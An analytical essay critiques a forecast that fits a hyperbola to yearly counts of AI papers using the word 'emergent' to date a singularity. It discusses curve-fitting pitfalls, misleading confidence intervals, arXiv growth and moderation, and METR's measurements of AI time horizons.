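R² peaks at about year 5.6 and declines on both sides, which is all the rule requires. The best-fitting hyperbola passes through 0.8, 2.1, 4.2, 7.8 and 16.0, and is almost indistinguishable from the data on a chart. In year 5, though, the hyperbola gives about 52, while the series reaches 32. By year 6, the predicted singularity has passed and the series is at 64.

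If you wait a year and fit the latest five points, 2 to 32, the date moves to year 6.6. A year later it moves to 7.6. The predicted singularity is always 1.6 years after the last data point. The date still moves later if you keep the old points, as most people would. With all six points from 1 to 32, it is about year 6.45.

Slower growth gives a more distant date. For the exponential in the earlier table, which starts at 12 and grows by 25% a year, the best-fitting "singularity" is in about year 11, seven years after the last point. So being eight years away doesn't make Pedersen's date more credible.

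The rule can also give a date for a logistic curve, which has no singularity. A logistic curve that starts at 1, nearly doubles each year at first and levels off at 100 has the values 1, 2.0, 3.9, 7.5 and 13.9 in years 0 to 4. From these values, the rule predicts a singularity in year 5.9, with an R² of 0.999, but the curve has reached only 38 by then. A year later, fitting the latest five points moves the date to year 7.3, so the predicted singularity is further away than it was the year before. Once the curve has visibly flattened, the rule gives no date.

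All of these dates arise in the same way. A hyperbola bends upwards more sharply as its pole moves closer. If the data bend upwards, a little bend improves the fit and too much worsens it, so the fit peaks at a pole date in between. That date is therefore a measure of how sharply the series bends.

### What the rule does get right

The rule rejects series that are perfectly straight or slowing down, which is a real improvement on Pedersen's first attempt. It is less reliable when a straight series is noisy. For the series 10, 20, 30, 40, 50, the rule gives no date. If the last value is 51, the best-fitting pole is somewhere past year 70, and if it is 49, the rule again gives no date. Random errors are as likely to bend a straight series up as down, so the rule would give it a date about half the time, although many of those dates would lie beyond any sensible search range.

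The paper count is probably not a case of this kind, because its peak is clear and its interval ends in 2041 instead of extending to infinity. Pedersen has found only that the count grew faster than a straight line, which is weaker than his statement that it is "actually going hyperbolic".

Taking logarithms is a simple way to tell exponential growth from hyperbolic growth. The logs of 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 rise in equal steps, while the logs of the earlier hyperbola, 12, 15, 20, 30 and 60, rise in growing steps. Pedersen took logs only of tokens per dollar. Steady exponential growth in papers would therefore almost certainly have produced a date, but a steady exponential fall in prices could not have. He suggests that a proper study would add more series, such as purchases of computing power, but any that had grown exponentially would add its own date unless he took its logs first.

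Pedersen might reply that he calls the pole "a phase transition marker, not a physical prediction". *Evidence for super-exponentially accelerating atmospheric carbon dioxide growth* (2011) likewise treats a singularity in an approximate model as a good sign that the system's behaviour is about to change. That reading needs evidence that the hyperbola describes the growth, and the paper compares its power law with an exponential. The hyperbola fitted to the doubling series has a pole in year 5.6, but the series keeps doubling after that.

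### Telling the curves apart

Pedersen could have fitted rival curves with three adjustable numbers, like his own, so that none had an advantage from being more flexible. Two such curves are an exponential with a baseline, abᵗ + c, and a simple logistic, which has a ceiling, a steepness and a midpoint. On the doubling series, the exponential fits better than the best hyperbola, with an RSS of zero compared with 0.12.

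With real data, the difference in fit may be too small to see, because an exponential can closely fit points from a hyperbola, and vice versa. For the hyperbolic values 12, 15, 20, 30 and 60, the best-fitting exponential gives 12.7, 14.5, 19.2, 30.8 and 59.8, with an R² of 0.999. But a tenth of a year before the pole, the true hyperbola is at 600 and the exponential is at about 122.

R² is a poor guide to such differences. Spiess and Neumeyer (2010), in *An evaluation of R2 as an inadequate measure for nonlinear models*, generated thousands of artificial data sets from one known S-curve, added noise, and fitted nine kinds of S-curve to each. Almost all the fits had an R² above 0.99, whether or not the curve was the true one. Even when the evidence favoured the true curve by hundreds to one, R² could differ only in the third to fifth decimal place. At a low level of noise, choosing the highest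 R² (adjusted for the number of parameters) identified the true curve 43% of the time, while choosing by AICc, a standard score that penalises extra parameters more strictly, identified it 82% of the time. At the highest noise level, AICc identified it only 49% of the time, so a better score can't make up for data that are too noisy.

The likelihood formula for comparing dates, RSS to the power −n/2, also works for comparing two curves with the same number of parameters. If a hyperbola has an R² of 0.995 and an exponential has 0.994, the exponential's RSS is 1.2 times as large. The likelihood ratio in favour of the hyperbola is then 1.2³⁰, or about 237 to 1, with 60 independent points, but less than 2 to 1 with five. Judging whether a hyperbola fits the paper count better than a rival curve therefore requires the rival's R² and the number of independent observations, as well as Pedersen's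 R².

A stricter test is to hide the latest data, fit each curve to the rest and see which one best predicts the hidden part. *EdgeBench* (2026), a study of how AI models improve over hours of practice at a task, used both methods. It compared several three-parameter S-curves, then fitted its preferred curve to the early hours only. That curve accurately predicted performance in the remaining hours for all five models. A similar test of Pedersen's forecast would fit a hyperbola and an exponential to the paper counts through, say, the end of 2023, then check which came closer to the counts for 2024 and 2025. For the doubling series, one new point would be enough, since the hyperbola predicts 52 and the exponential predicts 32.

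The S-curves that sceptics prefer need the same test. *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (Ge, Bastani and Bastani, 2026) fitted one to the time horizons of 15 leading AI models. A model's time horizon, as measured by the organisation METR, is the length of task it can complete, based on how long the task takes a skilled person. The S-curve had a much smaller squared error than METR's exponential and put the turning point on June 6, 2025, which was already in the past. The comparison favoured the S-curve because METR had fitted its exponential to the logarithms of the horizons. Ge and colleagues had too few models to hold any back for testing, and they offered the curve as a warning about fragile forecasts, not as a forecast. Astral Codex Ten's *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* reports that the next model released did not fit the curve.

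Sometimes the data can't show which kind of curve is right. *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* describes a reanalysis of METR's measurements of what AI models can do, in which four different curves fit about equally well. With steady exponential growth, models would reach tasks that take a person 125 years in mid-2032. With one kind of accelerating growth, they would reach them at the end of 2029, and with an S-curve, almost never. The analyst also tried a curve with a singularity, starting from a range of plausible dates and using the data to narrow it. The range hardly changed, so the data held almost no information about a singularity.

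### Does the date stay put?

Refitting the curve every year would be the easiest test for Pedersen to run. If the paper count is growing hyperbolically, fits in February 2027 and February 2030 should both still give a date near July 2034, apart from noise. If it is growing exponentially, the fitted date should move about a year later each year. In 2026, he could also have refitted the curve without the last year of counts, then without the last two, and compared the dates. His countdown can't show whether the date is receding because its target is fixed.

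Forecasts made from S-curves often fail this test. In *Sigmoids behaving badly*, Sandberg, Armstrong and colleagues (2021) simulated an epidemic and repeatedly fitted a logistic curve as cases came in. The estimated turning point stayed close to the date of each forecast until the real turning point arrived. They found the same pattern in predictions of peak oil, which forecasters kept calling imminent while world production rose.

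Early data contain plenty of information about how fast something is growing but very little about what will stop it, which also limits what anyone can say about the paper count. Sandberg and colleagues give an example in which growth is exactly exponential until it reaches half its ceiling. Before that point, not even perfect data could reveal where the ceiling is. METR chose not to fit a logistic curve to the results in its original paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), for much the same reason. The commenters who expected the paper count to flatten were probably right, but nobody could have used the chart to tell when that would happen either.

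A hyperbola that passed all these tests would be evidence of faster-than-exponential growth. It still wouldn't show that the quantity would reach the pole because, as Ord points out, the fit could fail once the quantity neared an upper limit.

*The Singularity Has a Distribution* (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2026) calculates how much evidence it would take to detect faster-than-exponential growth in an idealised model of AI research. In the model, improvements arrive at random, each one multiplies the AI's capability, and greater capability makes the next improvement arrive sooner on average. To distinguish this from improvements that arrive at a steady rate, you would need to observe about (12z²)^(1/3) × ℓ^(−2/3) waiting times. Here ℓ is the increase in the log of the arrival rate with each improvement, and *z* depends on the error rate you accept (1.645 for 5%).

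With the paper's illustrative feedback strength, a 10% improvement raises the arrival rate by 3.8%, and an observer needs to see about 29 such improvements to detect the acceleration. If each improvement doubles the capability, about eight are enough. With so few needed, acceleration could in principle be detectable long before any explosion. But the formula assumes that the observer sees every improvement and already knows both the starting rate and the size of the speed-up to look for, none of which is true of someone counting papers.

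### What "95% confidence" leaves out

Pedersen ends his interval where the fit crosses an F-threshold, a limit on how far the RSS may rise above its lowest value. The manual page *Calculation of confidence intervals* for LMFIT, a curve-fitting program, gives the usual formula. With three adjustable numbers, one of them held fixed, it accepts a date as long as

RSS ≤ RSS_min × (1 + F/(n − 3)),

where RSS_min is the RSS at the best date, *n* is the number of points and *F* comes from a standard table. For a 95% interval, *F* is about 18.5 with five points and about 4.0 with 60. The RSS can therefore grow roughly tenfold with five points, but by only 7% with 60.

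For the doubling series, this formula gives a 95% interval from year 5.0 to year 6.5. The series has no pole, so by year 7 the whole interval has passed without a singularity. The interval is wrong because the formula treats the gaps between the data and the best-fitting hyperbola as random noise, when they come entirely from fitting the wrong curve.

*Driving the Model to Its Limit*, a paper on fitting biological models, calls a quantity "identifiable" when its interval is bounded at both ends. Pedersen's pole is identifiable only if we assume that the growth is hyperbolic. Sandberg and colleagues call the result of such an assumption "spurious certainty", because the precision comes from the choice of curve, not the data.

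*Estimating epidemic exponential growth rate and basic reproduction number* shows how misleading a fitted curve can be. The study simulated 400 epidemics with a known growth rate and fitted a logistic curve to each. The resulting intervals for the growth rate were among the narrowest of any method tested, but only 43% contained the true rate. A more flexible curve raised that to 65%.

Even careful work can produce absurd certainty when it assumes a curve. In *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, Roodman (2020) fitted a model of accelerating growth to estimates of world economic output going back to 10,000 BCE. Under that model, the chance that output would never become infinite, starting from its 2019 level, was about 1 in 10⁶⁹. Roodman doesn't believe in infinite output, and reads the result as a hint that the world economy is less stable than the last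 two centuries suggest.

Pedersen concedes that his model "assumes stationarity", meaning that the pattern of growth stays the same. He expects that pattern to change, but his interval doesn't allow for it.

The interval also doesn't account for his choosing this series out of five because it had a peak. A straight but noisy series has about a 2.5% chance of bending upward enough to close the interval, and the best of five such series has about a 12% chance. That is still fairly low, so luck is a less likely explanation of the peak than ordinary exponential growth.

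### Counting the same papers twelve times

The threshold assumes that the errors at different points are independent. A trailing 12-month count breaks this assumption because consecutive totals share eleven months of papers. One unusually busy month, perhaps with a big conference deadline, raises twelve totals in a row. If the monthly errors are independent, the errors in consecutive totals have a correlation of 11/12, or about 0.92.

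Five years of monthly totals would look like 60 observations, though they cover only five separate years of papers. The formula above could let the RSS rise by 7% with 60 observations, or tenfold with five. The right allowance is somewhere in between, since the monthly totals add some information about the shape of the curve. The totals are also smoother than the monthly counts behind them, so any smooth curve appears to fit them better.

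Epidemiologists have made a similar mistake with running totals of cases. In *Avoidable errors in the modelling of outbreaks of emerging pathogens*, King, Domenech de Cellès and colleagues (2015) simulated 500 outbreaks at each of three noise levels. They estimated how many people each patient infects, once from weekly cases and once from the running total, using the same kind of interval as Pedersen. The estimates from running totals were about right on average, but the intervals were so narrow that those meant to contain the true value 99% of the time did so only about 25% of the time. Pedersen's interval may be less affected, because his counts drop papers after a year, whereas a running total never drops a case.

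The same illusion appeared in published research on the 2014 Ebola outbreak. *Mathematical modeling of the West Africa Ebola epidemic*, a review, found that uncertainty intervals from running totals were typically about 85% narrower than those from counts for each period, though it compared only 16 estimates. King and colleagues recommend never fitting a model to accumulated data. Pedersen could instead fit the number of papers in each month or year.

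If the overlap can't be avoided, a forecaster can at least rely less on statistics that assume independence. In *Curriculum Learning Teaches LLMs Long-Horizon Implicit Reasoning, Up To A Limit* (2026), a study of training language models, the correlation between neighbouring errors was above 0.8. The study therefore used AICc only to rank its curves, and compared them formally by how well they predicted held-out data.

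Even if the curve were right and the errors were independent, the interval would not account for chance events that change the course of growth. Pedersen's joke that "the stochasticity is in the universe, not the model" fairly describes the problem. In his model, noise affects each measurement but not the underlying curve. In reality, a single popular paper can start a line of research and affect every later year. Roodman's model includes shocks that persist in this way.

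Li, Gao and colleagues show that such randomness can leave the date uncertain until the end. In their model, the uncertainty about the time remaining shrinks only in proportion to that time, even for someone who knows every setting exactly. If the estimate is uncertain by four years when eight years remain, it will still be uncertain by four months when eight months remain.

### Do the milliseconds mean anything?

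Changing the data slightly shows how many digits of a fitted date are meaningful. If the last value of the doubling series is 17 instead of 16, the date moves from year 5.6 to year 5.4, almost three months earlier. If the series counted papers in thousands, one paper counted by mistake in the final year would move the date by about two hours, or some seven million milliseconds, so the last seven digits of a date given to the millisecond would be meaningless.

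The size of that shift depends on the data, so it would be different for Pedersen's. But paper counts are whole numbers, and changing a count by even one paper would move the date by more than a millisecond.

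## What does the count of papers about "emergent" behaviour measure?

The count measures how many AI papers use the word "emergent". That number would rise if AI surprised researchers more often, but also if more people wrote AI papers, if authors applied the word to more subjects, or if chatbots made papers quicker to write. Pedersen attributes the rise to "human attention", but his data can't separate attention from the other causes.

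In the text of his post, Pedersen gives neither the yearly counts nor the search that produced them. The counts depend on the search, because searching titles finds fewer papers than searching abstracts, "emergence" may or may not count as a match, and a search limited to one arXiv category depends on how authors label their work. Yearly counts from other sources are hard to find, so it isn't clear whether "emergent" appears in a growing share of AI papers or has merely kept pace with the field. The field's growth is much better documented and could produce a peak in R² by itself.

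### Computer science as a whole gets a date too

arXiv publishes the number of new computer science papers for each year. The table uses its *Article statistics for 2025* and the matching pages for 2018, 2019, 2020 and 2022. Computer science is broader than AI, but it contains arXiv's main AI categories.

| Year | New papers | Average yearly growth since the row above | 1 ÷ papers, in millionths |
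|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 38,163 | – | 26.2 |
| 2019 | 46,514 | 22% | 21.5 |
| 2020 | 59,288 | 27% | 16.9 |
| 2022 | 70,084 | 9% | 14.3 |
| 2025 | 136,823 | 25% | 7.3 |

From 2018 to 2020, the reciprocals of the yearly totals fell in almost equal steps, as they would on a hyperbola. Pedersen's formula passes exactly through those three totals and reaches infinity in October 2024. Growth then slowed. The formula gives about 128,000 papers for 2022, but authors posted 70,084 that year. The total for 2025 was large but finite.

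If you fit the formula to all five totals, R² is highest with the singularity in early 2030. The predicted singularity was a little under four years away at the end of 2020 and a little over four years away at the end of 2025. The predicted date recedes like this when growth is roughly exponential. An exponential with a baseline fits the five totals almost as well as the hyperbola, with an R² of 0.990 against 0.992. With so few points, that difference makes the hyperbola less than twice as likely as the exponential.

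Any word that appears in a constant share of computer science papers would get the same date as the total count of those papers. If 1% of them used "emergent" every year, the "emergent" count would be a hundredth of the total, and rescaling a series doesn't move its pole. So a peak in the "emergent" count doesn't show that emergence is attracting more interest than other subjects. Pedersen's date is about four years later than the date for the total, which suggests that his count curves upwards less sharply than the total count, although he may have fitted different years.

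### The share can't go to infinity

The number of "emergent" papers is the total number of papers multiplied by the share that use the word. That share can't exceed 100% however fascinated researchers become, so the count can reach infinity at a finite date only if the total does.

The share of papers that use a term is a better guide to interest in a topic than the count, and even very popular terms stop gaining share. The software blog Shape of Code tracks the percentage of papers whose abstracts contain "LLM" or "large language model". That percentage seems to have peaked or levelled off towards the end of 2025, only about three years after ChatGPT came out. The number of such papers could still have risen after that, because the total number of papers did.

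Sudden surges are also fairly common in AI research. *Topical Phase Transitions in Artificial Intelligence Research* (2026) tracks the subjects of papers accepted at five large conferences from 2017 to 2025. Papers on language models and diffusion models, which generate images, increased abruptly, while papers on reinforcement learning, or training by reward, increased steadily. The study calls the abrupt surges phase transitions, the same term Pedersen uses for his pole. By that definition, the field went through several such transitions in nine years without needing a mathematical singularity.

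The "AI" label has spread as well. MoClaw, a vendor of AI agent software, counted papers in arXiv's artificial intelligence category, cs.AI, and found 3,407 in 2018 and 45,131 in 2025. On those figures, the category's share of arXiv's computer science papers rose from about 8% to about 30%. MoClaw attributes part of this growth to fashion, because authors now add the AI label to papers they would once have filed only under language or machine learning. Its figures call for some caution, since it gives two different totals for its categories in 2025, 114,888 and 147,565. But if Pedersen searched only cs.AI, his count could have grown thirteenfold over those seven years without any change in how often authors used the word "emergent".

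### Have the months since February followed the curve?

Even if we had the counts, it would be too early to tell whether they are following Pedersen's hyperbola. On that curve, the amount above the baseline should have grown by only about 11% between publication and early December 2026. Most other growth curves could easily produce the same increase.

arXiv's lists for cs.AI give a rough idea of the pace. *Authors and titles for February 2025* (2025) has 3,645 entries, or about 130 a day, and *Authors and titles for October 2025* (2025) has 4,912, or 158 a day. By about May 10, *Authors and titles for 2026* had reached 19,667, or 151 a day. *Authors and titles for July 2026* had 4,580 on August 1, or 148 a day.

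The category was therefore busier in mid-2026 than in early 2025, but no busier than the previous October. October is an unfair comparison, because it was the busiest month for computer science in four of the five years in the table. arXiv as a whole received a record number of submissions in October 2026, so the summer figures don't show that growth had ended. The summer figures also aren't comparable with the sixfold rise in AI submissions that QbitAI reported, because the lists leave out rejected papers and include many whose main category is something else.

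### One word, several subjects

In physics, behaviour is emergent if it appears in a large collection of parts but not in any one of them. Freezing is an example, since a single water molecule can't freeze.

AI researchers were using the word "emergent" well before chatbots became popular. In one line of work, they give several programs a shared task and a way to send signals, then study the signalling system the programs develop. *Emergent Language* (2024), a survey of this research, lists 207 results on arXiv for "emergent communication" and 66 for "emergent language". Searches of arXiv and five other databases, plus some references followed by hand, produced 539 papers, of which the survey counts 181 as relevant. Searching for two-word phrases thus brought in about twice as many irrelevant papers as relevant ones, and a search for "emergent" alone probably brings in an even higher proportion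 of irrelevant papers.

The word "emergent" took on a new meaning in 2022. Researchers had noticed that language models failed at certain tasks until they reached a certain size, then suddenly did well. As Quanta Magazine (2024) recounts, a paper that August called these abilities "emergent" and described them as unpredictable, which would matter for safety because developers can't prepare for abilities they can't predict.

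Three researchers at Stanford University replied that the jumps could come from how people scored the models. According to the abstract of *Are Emergent Abilities of LLMs a Mirage*, scores that change smoothly with a model's accuracy show smooth, predictable improvement, while all-or-nothing scores can make the same improvement look sudden.

Suppose a model has to produce a ten-digit answer and has the same chance of getting each digit right. As that chance rises from 60% to 70%, 80%, 90% and 99%, the chance of a completely correct answer rises from 0.6% to 3%, 11%, 35% and 90%. Steady progress on individual digits can therefore look like a sudden ability to do arithmetic to someone who scores only whole answers.

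The reply weakened the claim that such abilities arrive without warning, at least for tasks where a smoother score exists. It did less to weaken the claim that they matter. A sum with nine of its ten digits correct is no use to someone who needs the exact answer, so a model can become useful suddenly even if its underlying accuracy has improved gradually.

The word "emergent" stayed in use after the dispute. In *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models*, Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci (2025) survey abilities from reasoning to coding and general problem-solving, which cover much of what people use these models for. An explainer of the same title from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology describes an even broader usage, in which every ability of a neural network is emergent, whether or not it appears suddenly. Engineers design the network's basic structure and training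 procedure, but everything the trained network can do is "discovered, not designed".

Since 2025, researchers have also written about "emergent misalignment", in which a model trained on one narrow kind of bad behaviour, such as writing insecure code, starts to behave badly in unrelated conversations. This is close to the kind of surprise Pedersen has in mind, so counting only those papers would suit his argument better than counting all papers about "emergent" behaviour.

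Pedersen describes his series as "the rate at which humans are discovering emergent AI behaviors". But a search for the word "emergent" counts papers that report a new ability, papers that call the ability a mirage and surveys that cover both. Debate over whether abilities are emergent therefore raises the count, just as new discoveries do.

### Cheaper papers and stricter rules

AI tools have made some kinds of paper very easy to write. arXiv's moderators complained of a flood of reviews of other people's research, many of them "little more than annotated bibliographies", according to an article carried by the cryptocurrency exchange MEXC. Senior researchers used to write a small number of these reviews, but by late 2025 arXiv was receiving hundreds a month. Computer science gained about 11,400 new papers a month on average that year, so the reviews were probably a few per cent of the total.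 Chatbots may have helped with many of the other papers too, so their full effect is much harder to estimate.

arXiv tightened its rules for computer science on October 31, 2025, according to Singh's (2025) essay for the research institute Data & Society. Reviews and position papers (papers that argue for a point of view) must now come with proof that a journal or conference has already accepted them after peer review. The Decoder, a news site about AI, reports that arXiv will probably reject papers without it.

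The number of new computer science papers fell by 17% from October to November 2025. It fell by 11% between the same months in 2022 and by 16% in 2020, so most of the drop looks seasonal. The "emergent" count may have fallen more sharply than the total, because such a broad term suits reviews and opinion pieces. A survey like the one Berti and colleagues released in March 2025 would now need proof of acceptance.

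arXiv has since become stricter. CERN Courier (2026) reports that authors now risk a year's suspension if they submit unchecked chatbot output, such as references to papers that don't exist. The magazine adds that rejection rates have risen, and that the number of submissions held back for review has risen faster still. Steinn Sigurðsson, arXiv's scientific director, told it that the increase in held-back papers puts a major strain on staff and volunteer moderators. engrXiv's *Wrap of 2025* (2025) describes similar trouble at a much smaller server for engineering papers, where moderators turned away roughly half of what they received.

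These rules make it harder to use future counts to test Pedersen's curve. He uses 12-month totals, so a change in the rules takes a year to affect them fully. The limit of two submissions a month comes less than a year after the rule on reviews, so every total from November 2025 to August 2027 mixes months with different rules. If the count flattens during that time, the cause could be moderation rather than a loss of interest.

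Junk can't account for all of the growth. The number of papers accepted at the five conferences in *Topical Phase Transitions in Artificial Intelligence Research* also grew exponentially, and those papers had passed peer review. One of the conferences, ICLR, accepted 198 papers in 2017 and roughly nineteen times as many in 2025. Fields outside computer science are growing too, though more slowly. ArXiv's astrophysics papers rose 14%, from 16,333 in 2024 to 18,660 in 2025, according to totals from *Astrophysics Wrapped 2025*, by Lewis, Shah and Alfred (2026), quoted on telescoper.blog.

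Chatbots could also change which words authors use. If chatbots use "emergent" especially often, the count would rise even if researchers were studying the same things as before. Papers unrelated to AI, in fields such as astrophysics, could help to test this. If the word also became more common in those papers after 2022, writing tools would be a likely cause. If it became more common only in AI papers, Pedersen's explanation would be more plausible.

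### Is it a measure of attention?

The case for using the count is that researchers spend weeks or months on a paper and put their names to it, so thousands of them are unlikely to write about something that doesn't interest them. arXiv also records the date of each paper. A tutorial from Systems Mechanobiology treats arXiv counts as a public record of research attention, and separates long-term trends from conference seasons and unusual bursts. It uses a burst as a reason to read the papers, which seems reasonable for this kind of data.

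The count is a flawed measure of excitement, though, because it also rises when there are more researchers. If 1,000 researchers each write one paper about emergence this year and 2,000 do so next year, the count doubles even if no one is more excited. This is close to what has happened in computer science as a whole, where Li and colleagues found that new authors account for nearly all the recent growth in papers. Pedersen could fairly claim that more researchers bring more attention in total, but his claim that people are "freaking out" at an accelerating rate needs evidence about individuals, such as the share of each researcher's work that deals with emergence.

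It also needs evidence about people who don't write papers, such as search traffic, news coverage and how long AI stories stay popular on social media. These would measure public attention more directly, and they could move quite differently from the paper count. A frightening news story can hold the public's attention for a week without leading to any research. A technical dispute about scoring can also produce dozens of papers that hardly anyone outside the field hears about.

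Pedersen leaves open whether researchers' excitement comes before or after the events that matter. With the abilities of language models, it came after researchers saw jumps in performance, which they then named and argued about the name. The excitement could still come before a wider public reaction. MoClaw says that arXiv's category counts run six to twelve months ahead of the mainstream, but it offers no test of that. Even if it is right, a lead of a year wouldn't help much with a forecast for 2034.

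Pedersen could fairly easily build a better series. He could publish his query, count only the phrases that refer to surprising behaviour in AI models, read a sample of the results to see how many are relevant, and divide by the number of AI papers posted in the same period. If that share rose faster and faster, he would have decent evidence that researchers' interest in emergence was accelerating. But the share can't exceed 100%, so he would need something else to set the date of the singularity.

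## Are the machines improving in a straight line?

Pedersen says that machines are improving "at a constant rate" while people react to them faster and faster. His claim about machines depends on the scales he chose. A straight line in his token series means exponential growth, a flattening line in his exam series may only mean that scores are close to 100%, and a straight line in his release series could hide a pole. Better measures of what models can do show roughly exponential growth, which has sped up since 2024.

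You can't call progress constant without knowing what counts as an equal step. Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that AI capability has no scale with equal units, unlike temperature, where one more degree Celsius always means the same amount of warming. So whether AI appears to be improving steadily, exponentially or hardly at all depends partly on the scale. Some scales are still more useful than others because they measure something people care about, such as the length of a job or its price.

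### Pedersen's four machine series

Suppose a dollar buys 16,700 tokens in year 0 and 5.3 times as many each year after that, reaching 2.5 million in year 3. Pedersen takes the logarithm of the yearly figures and rescales them to 0, 0.33, 0.67 and 1, which form a straight line. In raw tokens, the gain is about 72,000 in the first year and 2 million in the third. A straight line on his chart therefore means that tokens per dollar grow by a constant percentage each year, which is the exponential growth he tells readers not to use.

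The example is fairly realistic. Pedersen lists Gemini Flash at 2.5 million tokens per dollar, and 16,700 tokens per dollar matches OpenAI's original price for GPT-4's output, $60 per million tokens. The ratio between them is 150, a figure he mentions. He also says the values span five orders of magnitude, which can't be right, because a model 100,000 times as expensive as Gemini Flash would cost $40,000 per million tokens. The mistake doesn't affect his date.

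The series also mixes cheap models with expensive ones. Pedersen notes that Claude Opus 4.5 costs more than the older DeepSeek-R1, so the line falls whenever a company releases a better but more expensive model. The price of a fixed level of ability would measure progress better.

MMLU scores can't diverge, because no model can score above 100%. OpenAI's o1, which came out in December 2024, scored 91.8%. That left later models at most 8.2 points to gain, so the exam has been little use for measuring progress since then.

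Scores can also flatten while models keep improving at the same rate. If a model's chance of answering correctly follows a logistic curve, equal steps in ability can take its score from 50% to 73%, 88%, 95% and 98%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet made one mistake in about every 8.5 questions and o1 made one in about every 12.2, a 43% improvement in questions per mistake that appears on Pedersen's chart as 3.5 points.

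Whether the release intervals improve in a straight line depends on how Pedersen inverted them, which he doesn't explain. If the gaps shrink steadily, subtracting them from a fixed number gives a straight line, but counting releases per year gives a hyperbola that goes to infinity at a finite date.

Recent gaps between models don't show a clear trend. METR (2026) published its evaluation of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 on June 9, the day the model came out. Its evaluation of Mythos 5.1 followed 84 days later, and that of Mythos 5.2 69 days after that. The previous winter, the gap between Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 was about two and a half months. Extrapolating from only the last two gaps, by subtracting 15 days each time, would leave no time between Anthropic's releases after March 15, 2027. Including other companies' models would give different gaps, and which of them belong to the "frontier"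 is a matter of judgment.

The last series, the share of code that AI writes, has two points and a ceiling of 100%. It too can rise slowly while a related measure, the ratio of AI-written to human-written lines, rises quickly. AI writes one line for every human line at a share of 50%, nine at 90%, and 99 at 99%. These ratios don't measure how much faster the work gets done. Thomas Kwa, writing about Anthropic's code output, points out that other work can be a bottleneck. If researchers spend half their time on coding and the other half on work that has to keep up with it, even instant code can only double their output.

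### How long a task can a model complete?

METR's time horizons avoid some of these problems because they have no ceiling at 100%. According to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR times skilled professionals on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and then has a model attempt the same tasks several times. METR fits a curve to the model's success rate as tasks get longer, and the 50% horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%. A two-hour horizon means the model succeeds about half the time on tasks that take a person two hours. The model itself usually needs much less time.

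The time horizons have grown exponentially, but not at a fixed rate. *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (ryan_greenblatt, August 2025) estimated the doubling time in different periods. *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post about METR's early 2026 update, gave a shorter doubling time for recent models. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, November 2026) reported the latest figure.

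| Period | Doubling time | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| Long-run average, as of August 2025 | 210 days | 3.3 times |
| 2024 | 185 days | 3.9 times |
| January to August 2025 | 135 days | 6.5 times |
| Recent models, as of early 2026 | 3.5 months | 11 times |
| Recent models, as of November 2026 | 3.6 months | 10 times |

The doubling time roughly halved and then stayed about the same through 2026. That looks more like a switch to a faster exponential than like a hyperbola, whose doubling time would have kept shrinking. But the periods overlap, and an average over a year or more can hide a recent change. *METR Time Horizons* predicted that growth would slow in 2026 or 2027, once companies could no longer increase their spending on reinforcement learning so quickly. Growth hadn't slowed by November.

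Even people who follow these numbers closely underestimated the progress. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) recalls predicting in January that the longest horizon at the end of the year would be about 24 hours, with a one-in-five chance of more than 40. The record was then about five hours. Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours within weeks, and by November OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could complete tasks that take a person about a working week.

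Pedersen could have used this series. His formula passes exactly through the horizons of GPT-5 (2.3 hours), Opus 4.5 (5 hours) and Opus 4.6 (12 hours), with its pole in early April 2026, two months after his post. That pole is no more meaningful than the others his rule produces from exponential growth. But the series undermines his conclusion that "We are the ones accelerating!", because it measures machine ability and bends upwards more sharply than his paper count. He found acceleration only among people because of the machine measures he chose and how he scaled them.

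The horizon estimates for individual models are quite uncertain. METR's confidence interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, and METR warned that its tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. METR (2026) also found that correcting one modelling mistake lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20%. In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presented an update with much longer tasks, although its full title adds that the capabilities "are getting harder to measure".

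The doubling time is more reliable. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) allowed for errors in the human times, which METR had treated as exact. A consistent error in those times could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way, but the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. The doubling time could still be wrong if METR recruited stronger people for the harder tasks.

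*On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) questions whether every doubling represents the same amount of progress. Using 228 tasks and 26 models, it finds that two-minute and 30-minute tasks are almost equally hard for AI. Raising a model's horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Models covered most of the harder stretch in 2025, just as horizons began doubling faster, so the horizons probably understate how much progress sped up.

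### A pole that has already passed

Half a year before Pedersen's post, a user of the forum LessWrong called Valentin2026 fitted a hyperbola to METR's data in *Hyperbolic trend with upcoming singularity fits METR capabilities estimates*. The formula was H = A/(t_c − t)^q, where *H* is the time horizon, t_c is the date of the pole and *q* sets the shape of the curve. With q = 1, this is Pedersen's formula without a baseline. The exponent *r* in the earlier growth equation equals 1 + 1/q, so the curve gets closer to an exponential as *q* increases.

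Valentin2026 took the idea from physics, where some quantities diverge in this way near a phase transition. With *q* = 1, the hyperbola's mean squared error was a third of the exponential's, and higher values of *q* fitted even better. Valentin2026 treated values above 3 as implausible, partly because such exponents are usually close to 1 in physics. Its fitted curves reached infinity on November 6, 2025 (*q* = 1), May 6, 2026 (*q* = 2) and November 15, 2026 (*q* = 3). The post added that infinite time horizons would not be a technological singularity, since a model could do any software engineer's job and still be unable to make research breakthroughs.

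Valentin2026 had published the code, and another user, gjm, found a serious mistake in it. The program fitted the hyperbola to the horizons themselves but the exponential to their logarithms. On a log scale, predicting 100 minutes when the answer is 140 is as bad as predicting 10 when the answer is 14, but with the raw numbers the first squared error is 100 times as large. The hyperbola was therefore fitted mainly to the few longest horizons, while the exponential was not. The program then scored both on the raw numbers, which favored the hyperbola.

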